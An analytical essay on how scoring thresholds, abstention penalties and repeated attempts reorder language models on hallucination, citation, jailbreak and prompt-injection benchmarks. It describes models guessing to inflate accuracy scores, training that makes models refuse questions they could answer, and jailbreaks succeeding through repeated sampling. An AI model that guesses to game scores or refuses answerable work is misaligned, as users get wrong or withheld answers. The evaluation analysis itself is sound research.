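| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 64.0% (5th) | 69.3% (4th) |
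| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% (7th) | 74.7% (7th) | 80.0% (6th) |
| Command R | 68.0% (8th) | 84.0% (10th) | 92.0% (10th) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9th) | 77.3% (8th) | 84.0% (8th) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% (10th) | 78.7% (9th) | 85.3% (9th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from a tie for third place to seventh as the threshold for failure drops. In 16 of its 75 summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition, and no other model had more than ten such summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swap first place, but the gaps between them are only three and four summaries and may be due to chance. Seven of the 45 pairs of models change order somewhere in the table, and three of those seven include Claude.

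Whether Claude comes out ahead in those three pairs depends on how much a benign addition counts. If a questionable span counts half as much as an unwanted one, Claude does less harm than Llama 3.1 8B when a benign addition counts less than half as much as an unwanted one, and less harm than Gemini 1.5 Flash when it counts less than a third as much. Phi-3 mini comes out ahead of Claude only if a benign addition counts almost as much as an unwanted one, which few readers would accept. Claude's seventh place therefore depends on treating benign additions, which are true, much like unwanted ones.

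These figures come from the version Bao and colleagues published in 2025. The 2024 preprint, the source of the 39% quoted earlier for GPT-4o, had fewer passages but showed the same pattern. In the preprint, Claude ranked fourth on unwanted errors (49.2%) and seventh when all three labels counted (83.6%). The preprint's percentages imply 61 summaries per model, although its text gives 66 passages.

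Bao and colleagues kept a passage only if detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. This rule tends to exclude summaries with obvious inventions and plainly faithful ones, leaving more borderline cases, which pass or fail depending on the threshold. The threshold therefore probably matters more for these passages than it would for ordinary articles.

The scale also mixes severity with doubt. A questionable span may not be an error, yet it ranks worse than a benign one, which is certainly unsupported. The annotators agreed well when there were only two classes, consistent and unwanted (0.749 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement dropped to 0.679 when benign was added as a third class, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign summaries were counted as consistent. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement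 was sometimes close to zero. The column that most affects Claude's rank therefore includes labels on which people agree less.

### Should true but unsupported additions count?

The case for counting true additions as errors is that a summary should tell the reader what the document says. A true addition misreports that, and a reader who trusts it may later cite the document for something it doesn't contain. The document may also be newer than the model's training data or deliberately different from common practice, so what the model adds may be outdated or may not apply. Readers can't tell a true addition from a false one without checking, which is the work the summary was supposed to save them.

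The FaithBench figures give little support to the further argument that a model that often adds facts from memory will eventually add false ones. Among summaries with nothing questionable or unwanted in them, benign additions appeared in 16 of 29 from Claude and 6 of 12 from Command R, the two highest shares. Yet Claude had one of the lowest rates of unwanted errors and Command R one of the highest. Benign additions did not predict unwanted errors here, though ten models are too few to rule out a link.

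The main counterargument is that no summary relies on the document alone. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary stated that he had won the Masters six times. A reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would call the summary faithful, while one who doesn't would find no support for it in the article. If such sentences count as failures, a model loses points for giving readers background they need to understand the article.

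Ding and colleagues also argue that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. One FaithBench passage describes a day with five holes-in-one, which equaled a record. A summary credited the record to one player who had hit two of them. Of four annotators, one called this error benign and two called it questionable, although the summary is wrong. In another case, every annotator accepted a summary that dated a literary prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage identified the year only as the prize's 46th.

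Their solution is a separate class with a stricter definition. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page. Ding and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench passages, including new summaries by later models. About 14% of the sentences were unfaithful and another 8% were out-dependent.

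About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 15% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its failure rate is therefore about 6% or 21%, depending on whether the second group counts as failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of unfaithful sentences, 3%. No model had a larger share of out-dependent or ambiguous sentences than GPT-5, so Claude does better than GPT-5 under either rule.

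That 3% is hard to reconcile with FaithBench, where 48% of Claude's summaries contained an unwanted error. The summaries in the new set average five sentences, so if Claude's were typical, errors in 3% of its sentences could affect at most about 15% of its summaries. Ding and colleagues removed passages less than twice as long as their summaries, and Claude may have done badly on those. But much of the gap probably comes from the labeling, because Ding and colleagues had a second annotator review each label, while FaithBench used the harshest label from two or more annotators.

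Evaluators should report the rate of true additions separately, as both groups did. A law firm can then add the two rates, and a news app can ignore the rate of true additions. A merged rate is useful only to people who share the evaluator's view of what a summary is for.

### FaithJudge and the Vectara leaderboard

Annotators can't label every new model's output, so later rankings rely on automatic judges, which apply their own thresholds. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge called FaithJudge. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini a passage, several existing summaries of it with human labels, and a new summary to check. These labelled examples illustrate the mistakes that summaries of that passage tend to contain.

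Tamber and colleagues first changed the pooling rule so that a summary received the most severe label that a majority of its annotators gave, instead of the worst label from any annotator. With the same summaries and annotations, the number of unwanted summaries fell from 424 to 396 out of 750, and the number of fully consistent ones rose from 175 to 203.

They then compared FaithJudge's verdicts, which are simply "consistent" or "inconsistent", with these labels.

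| Majority label | Summaries | Share FaithJudge flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

FaithJudge therefore has no sharp threshold. A summary's chance of failing rises with the severity of its worst error, and FaithJudge still fails about two in five summaries whose only errors are benign additions. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third verdict, the judge correctly labelled only ten of the 84 benign summaries and labelled most of the others consistent, so they kept the two-way verdict. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84% was measured without the benign and questionable summaries.

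When all three kinds of human label were counted, FaithJudge ranked six of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order to the annotators. The older automatic leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, reversed 16. But in Bao and colleagues' published table, the same comparison with Vectara's leaderboard gives only five reversals. The two papers pooled the human labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed in between, so the claim that FaithJudge follows human rankings more closely is less certain than the gap between six and 16 makes it look.

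In late 2025 Vectara replaced the older leaderboard's articles, which numbered about 1,000, with more than 7,700, some of them far longer. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, still rates each summary as a whole, from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, while FaithJudge's ranking counts invalid responses as failures.

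The 0.5 threshold applies to the detector's score, which does not measure harm. A summary that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.01, and an obvious but trivial slip could score lower than a subtle error in a drug dose. Vectara's prompt tells models to use only the passage, without inferring or using their own knowledge. Adding a true fact therefore violates the prompt, which makes it fairer to count the addition against the model.

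In the first results, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while its much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. These rates don't show whether the stronger models invent more, or whether they infer and explain more despite the instruction. Separate rates for benign and unwanted errors would show the difference. Vectara sells the detector that produces the scores, and its staff helped write both FaithBench and FaithJudge, so outside checks of these rankings would be valuable.

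### Fabricated citations

A threshold can also change the order of models when the test is whether a citation refers to a real paper. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references on about 100 topics and collected 69,557 citations. A program looked for the closest real publication in three databases and scored the match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted citations that scored below 80 as hallucinated, then repeated the count with a cutoff of 65.

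| Model | Hallucinated, cutoff 80 | Hallucinated, cutoff 65 | Share of failures that pass at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% (1st) | 9.3% (1st) | 18% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% (2nd) | 17.8% (5th) | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% (3rd) | 14.0% (3rd) | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% (4th) | 11.8% (2nd) | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% (5th) | 16.7% (4th) | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% (6th) | 23.8% (10th) | 50% |
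| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% (7th) | 18.1% (7th) | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% (8th) | 19.2% (8th) | 61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% (9th) | 18.0% (6th) | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% (10th) | 22.8% (9th) | 60% |

GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth because few of its failures were near misses. Nearly two thirds of Llama 4 Maverick's failures were near misses, so it rises from fourth to second. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.758.

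Naser describes the ranking as steadier than this, with the top three and bottom two unaffected by the cutoff and only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano moving more than one place. In the table, however, Maverick replaces GPT-5-nano in the top three, and Llama 4 Scout climbs three places out of the bottom two, where Kimi replaces it. The table is almost certainly right, since its counts yield the published percentages and its ranks yield the published correlation of 0.758. Naser also attributes Kimi's fall to an unusually large number of near misses, but the counts show that Kimi had fewer than the models ranked just below it, so it gained less when the cutoff dropped.

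The cutoff of 65 is better than the cutoff of 80 for deciding whether a cited paper exists. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations from each of three score bands. The cited paper was real for all 75 citations that scored 80 or more, 71 of the 75 that scored from 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. If these samples are typical, about 60% of the citations counted as hallucinated at the cutoff of 80 refer to real papers. Excluding those would lower the overall hallucination rate from 42% to about 17%, close to the rate at the cutoff of 65.

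An editor who wants to print a reference without correcting it has reason to prefer the stricter cutoff of 80, because a near miss may have the wrong year or a garbled title. But a reference with the right title and year and entirely wrong authors would still pass, with a score of exactly 80.

A cutoff below 65 might change the order again. Naser calls a citation a "distant chimera" if it scores from 30 to 49 and only loosely resembles a real paper. These make up 37% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, but only 1–3% for nearly every other model. As a share of all citations, they are about 4% for GPT-5-mini and 7% for GPT-5-nano, compared with less than 2% for most other models. GPT-5-mini could therefore lose first place if only citations with little or no resemblance to a real paper counted as failures, though that would also depend on how many citations each model invented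 outright.

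## What happens to the order when a model may decline to answer?

Naser counted only the citations that models supplied, so declining a request could not add to a model's failures. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the order can depend on whether declined questions stay in the denominator. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI published accuracy and hallucination rates on these questions for seven models without web access. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

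| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% (3rd) | 5% | 42% (1st) |
| o3 | 54% | 46% (4th) | 0% | 46% (2nd) |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | 47% (5th) | 7% | 51% (3rd) |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% (6th) | 4% | 54% (4th) |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% (1st) | 52% | 54% (4th) |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% (2nd) | 58% | 74% (6th) |
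| o4-mini | 24% | 75% (7th) | 1% | 76% (7th) |

GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5-thinking, gave wrong answers to 26% of all the questions, compared with 40% for the larger model. But it attempted fewer than half of them, and 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 42% for the larger model. The smaller model therefore gives fewer wrong answers over a whole set of questions, but someone deciding whether to believe a single answer has more reason to trust one from the larger model.

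The two models' scores on attempted questions aren't fully comparable, because each model attempted a different set. The small model probably declined mostly hard questions. If so, its 54% comes from the easier part of the test, and the 12-point gap understates the difference in knowledge between the models.

All of this assumes that both published figures are shares of all questions. The card doesn't state the denominator, and it describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". If both figures were shares of attempted questions, they would add up to 100% for every model, but for GPT-5-thinking-mini they add up to 48%. The hallucination rate alone can't be a share of attempts either, because OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists the same model's results as 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% declined, which add up to 100%.

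### Putting a price on wrong answers

A single score can take account of both right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. Then

score = share right − L × share wrong

When the penalty L is 0, the score is plain accuracy, and GPT-5-thinking leads 0.55 to 0.22. Its lead shrinks as L rises because it gives more wrong answers than the small model. The two models tie when 0.55 − 0.40L = 0.22 − 0.26L, at an L of about 2.4. At any higher penalty, the small model scores higher.

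A penalty also implies how confident a model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, while declining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, call this minimum the confidence target, t. Solving for the penalty gives

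L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3 and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) The two GPT-5 models tie at a penalty of 2.4, which corresponds to a target of about 70%.

The tie falls at 70% because, per 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking gives 33 more right answers and 14 more wrong answers than the small model, or 47 more in total. On balance, 70% of its additional answers are right, so they help only someone whose target is below 70%. Because OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, the true tie could be anywhere from about 68% to 72%.

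At the tie, however, both models score about −0.39, so a program that declined every question would beat them both with a score of zero. A model scores above zero only if the target is lower than its accuracy on the questions it attempts, which is 58% for GPT-5-thinking and 46% for the small model. The small model therefore overtakes the large one only at targets that neither model meets, and a buyer with such a target shouldn't rely on either model's memory.

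### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When a test scores only accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so even a wild guess can only help. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will score higher than a model that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers tune their models to tests scored this way. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

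OpenAI's o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%, by answering 51 more of every 100 questions instead of declining. Overall, it gets about two more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues published a new version of the argument in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and directly tested whether o4-mini's lead comes from guessing. In their own run of SimpleQA, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and GPT-5-mini, the developers' version of the small GPT-5 model, on 16.0%. When they told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that the older o4-mini had led only because it guessed more.

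They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. With this safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%. Its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how often it declines. Telling models the penalty can itself change their order. The last two columns of this table show scores per 100 questions without the safeguard, calculated as right answers minus wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

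| Model | Right answers, rule not stated | Right minus wrong, rule not stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last of the four models on accuracy, second when wrong answers are penalized but the models aren't told, and last again when they are told. It holds second place by only two points, and Kalai and colleagues ran all the models on default settings and don't offer the results as a controlled comparison. But GPT-5 and Grok 4 gained far more than Claude from being told the rule, so scores penalized only afterwards partly reflect how models behave when they don't know that wrong answers will count against them.

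A buyer may want to know how a model behaves when it hasn't been told the scoring rule, since users rarely state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues concede. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence target of 80%. It doesn't tell the products the rule, in order to measure them as sold.

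The evidence that scoring rules cause hallucinations is weaker than the evidence that they reward them. The safeguard experiment shows that a developer would lose accuracy by adopting the safeguard, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

### Do models respond to penalties as intended?

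A stated penalty helps only if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they responded to an explicit option to abstain but barely to the stakes. At a confidence target of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by less than one percentage point.

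The four leading models in the Nature study declined more often as the target rose, so Moon's result may not extend to large models. But they didn't decline nearly often enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the safeguard.

Developers could also build the penalty into training, but this can teach a model to refuse everything, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) shows mathematically. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, including on questions it would get right. As the model answers less, the training signal that could reverse the change weakens. The usual restraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour weakens at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.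 In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty took fewer than ten training steps to stop the model answering questions it could still solve.

This collapse requires particular conditions, and other outcomes have been reported. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues propose training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers only after deployment. A hospital and a quiz app could then set different targets for the same model.

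No single penalty suits both of them, so *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing rankings over a range of penalties. For two models, this requires one extra number, the penalty at which they tie.

### Three leaders on one benchmark

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a combined score. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The combined score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

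On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, a different model leads on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest combined score (54).

Readers often take the hallucination rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis actually divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were *not* right, which include declined questions and partly correct answers:

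hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals the rate multiplied by the share not answered correctly, or the accuracy minus the combined score. Some figures below were calculated this way, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Combined score |
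|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable answered only 22% of the questions wrongly, so its 69% hallucination rate is less alarming than it would be as a share of all answers. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, mistakenly defined the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It then reported that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. The model had answered about 40% of the questions wrongly.

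The misreading can reverse the order of two models. On the original version of the test, GPT-5 at its high setting had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro (81% against 88%), but it answered more questions wrongly (about 49% against 40%). Its rate was lower because the rate is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, and GPT-5 had more of those.

For the same reason, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, so its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 50%.

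The combined score avoids this problem, but its order depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable and Carbon tie at a penalty of about 0.5, so Fable is the better choice if you think a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right one does good. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16% of the questions and GPT-5 at its high setting was right on 39%, but Haiku finished ahead because its hallucination rate was only 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5. That change alone would have put GPT-5 ahead, since the two models tie at 0.83.

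### The cost of declining

They suggest a lower penalty because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. No real model came close to declining everything, and by October 2026 the leaders were far above zero. But a model that never answers would still rank first on hallucination rate, with a perfect 0%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5 led on both accuracy and the combined score. Gemini 4 Argon is surely much more useful than MiniCPM5-1B, but it can't have got more than about half of the questions right, or its combined score would have been among the top three.

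The same weakness affects Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026) explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and that the share of responses that are not correct but also not hallucinations, out of all responses that are not correct, makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would earn that full 5%. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would earn the same total, all of it from accuracy.

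How much users lose when a model declines depends on how often the withheld answers would have been right. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to stop declining, its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Only about one in ten of the withheld answers would have been right, so users had lost little.

Even a justified refusal can harm someone who needs an answer and has nowhere else to get it. The scores above don't penalize declining. If declining a question loses half a point, the penalty for a wrong answer at which GPT-5-thinking-mini and GPT-5-thinking score equally rises from about 2.4 to 4.

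Evaluators must also decide what counts as declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether 17 models hold back from actions they shouldn't take. In 17.8% of the runs where holding back was right, the model took no critical action but gave the user no explanation, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Counting these runs as successes raises Kimi K2.5's main score by 24 points and changes the order of the models considerably (a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original). The stricter rule seems right for an assistant, because when it stops without explanation, the user doesn't know whether to supply missing information, approve the action or do the job by hand.

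## What changes when each request is tried many times?

A model that declines a harmful request may comply when someone sends it again, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can therefore report two different failure rates for the same requests. The one-try rate is the share of requests that fail on a single attempt, and the any-of-K rate is the share that fail at least once in K attempts. (Red-teamers take the attacker's side and call these failures successes.)

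Suppose model X fails every time on 2% of requests and never on the rest, while model Y has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request.

| Attempts per request | X's requests that fail at least once | Y's requests that fail at least once | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | Y |
| 2 | 2% | 1.99% | Y, barely |
| 3 | 2% | 2.97% | X |
| 10 | 2% | 9.6% | X |
| 100 | 2% | 63% | X |

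Y looks safer than X when each request is tried once, but worse when each is tried three or more times. Yet however often a tester repeats the requests, about 2% of X's responses and 1% of Y's are failures. Two evaluators with the same log of 100 attempts per request could therefore rank the models in opposite orders, depending on what they count.

### Average risk and its spread

Let pᵢ be the chance that request i fails on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the request fails at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K, which is the any-error formula with attempts in place of claims. Averaging over the requests gives

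any-of-K rate = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

When K is 1, this is simply the average risk, m. When K is 2, it simplifies to

any-of-2 rate = 2m − m² − v

where v is the variance of the risk, a measure of how much it differs between requests. If two models have the same one-try rate, the one with the more uneven risk has the lower any-of-2 rate, just as clustered errors spoil fewer answers.

For a given one-try rate and any K above 1, the any-of-K rate is highest when every request carries the same risk, and lowest when each request either always fails or never does. A model with a one-try rate of 20% could have an any-of-49 rate anywhere from 20% to more than 99.9%.

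A test with one try per request estimates the average risk. As K grows, the any-of-K rate approaches the share of requests that can fail at all, which is 2% for X and 100% for Y.

### One response against the best of 392

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method with an established one, GCG. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

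Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two scores were based on different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own method, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. They generated only one response to each request with GCG. If a model fails on a request 1% of the time, it has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts, so a method could score close to 0.89 even if it rarely works on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well.

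To measure how much repetition contributes, they then sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, trying each request 49 times under each of 49 settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness.

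The difference comes from how risk was spread across requests. As the settings became more random, many requests became less likely to fail, while others that had almost never failed acquired a small risk of failing. The average risk hardly changed, but the risk was spread more evenly, so the models became less like X and more like Y. Huang and colleagues had claimed that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. In this experiment, that was mostly true only for someone who could try each request many times.

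If repetition matters this much, a jailbreak should have to do better than repeating the unmodified request, and few clearly do. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request but trying the unmodified requests only once. Llama 2 7B Chat failed on 31% of the unmodified requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, a very random setting, and the model failed at least once on 83% of them. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best method reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%.

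Different judges produced the two sets of figures, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses. The higher temperature may also explain part of the rise from 31% to 83%. Responses at this temperature are often garbled, so the result depends more than usual on whether the judge can recognize nonsense. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that most of the 17 methods achieve more than simply repeating the request.

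### A 32-point lead becomes a 50-point deficit

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They later changed how many responses two of the methods, DeepInception and rewriting, could draw from one of the models, Vicuna-7B. The same judge assessed all the responses.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting | Leader |
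|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response per request) | 64% (up to 25 responses, from five separate searches) | Rewriting, by 32 points |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (up to five responses, from one search) | DeepInception, by 50 points |

This reverses the order of two attack methods, not of two models. Vicuna had the highest overall failure rate of the three models under every judge in the study, and Nguyen and colleagues report that they found no reversal in the models' overall order.

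For rewriting, the revision also changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The number of searches could matter because each step of a search builds on the last, and a single search may get stuck where one of five would have got through. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

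A larger budget seems to be enough to explain rewriting's original lead. If one search has a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent searches would succeed on 58% of requests. The observed figure was 64%, but with only 50 requests, the gap could easily be chance. For DeepInception, if every request had carried the same 32% risk of failure per response, five responses would have produced at least one failure on 85% of requests. The observed figure was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder to break than others.

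In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software they used. With one response per request, none had failed. With 100, half of them failed at least once according to the judge with the strictest instructions, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. (A judge that only looked for refusal phrases failed all 50.)

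Finding no failures when each request is tried once is weak evidence that a model is safe when requests are repeated. For half of requests to fail at least once in 100 tries, the average risk of failure per attempt must be at least 0.7%. If every request carried exactly that risk, trying 50 requests once each would still produce no failures about 70% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues say the result suggests that safety training makes harmful responses less likely but doesn't rule them out. They call this a hypothesis because some of the extra failures may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as failures.

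### Do models change places in published data?

The best evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Several of these tests report results for different numbers of attempts. They usually count scenarios rather than requests, and an attempt may be a different attack on the same scenario instead of an exact repeat. The mathematics is the same if pᵢ is the share of attacks that succeed in scenario i.

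When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of results at one, ten and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
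|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places between one attempt and ten, but they are effectively tied at one attempt, where the gap is only 0.1 points. Their gap of about four points at 100 attempts is more informative. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet grows from one point to 13.

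Risk clearly varied between scenarios for all five models. If every scenario had carried the same risk, 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once in more than 99% of them even for Opus, but Opus withstood all 100 attempts in over a third. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but 200 attempts succeeded at least once in only 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

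Reversals also appear in tests where Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains the first four pairs below. The last pair comes from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Models | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
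|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, with safeguards | Fable 5.1 / Opus 5 | 0.07% / 0.18% | 2 / 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, without safeguards | Fable 5 / Opus 5 without thinking | 2.50% / 3.57% | 6 / 4 of 14 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with safeguards | Fable 5.1 / Sonnet 5 | 12.80% / 15.76% | 36 / 35 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with safeguards | Opus 5 / Fable 5 | 18.21% / 34.09% | 40 / 39 of 40 |
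| Coding, July version, with safeguards | Sonnet 5 / Opus 5 | 0.09% / 0.18% | 5 / 4 of 40 |

In every row, the first model has the lower share of successful attempts but more broken scenarios. The top row shows the same pattern as X and Y on a smaller scale. Attackers succeeded five times against Opus 5, always in the same scenario, and twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Anthropic calls the difference between these two models indistinguishable from noise.

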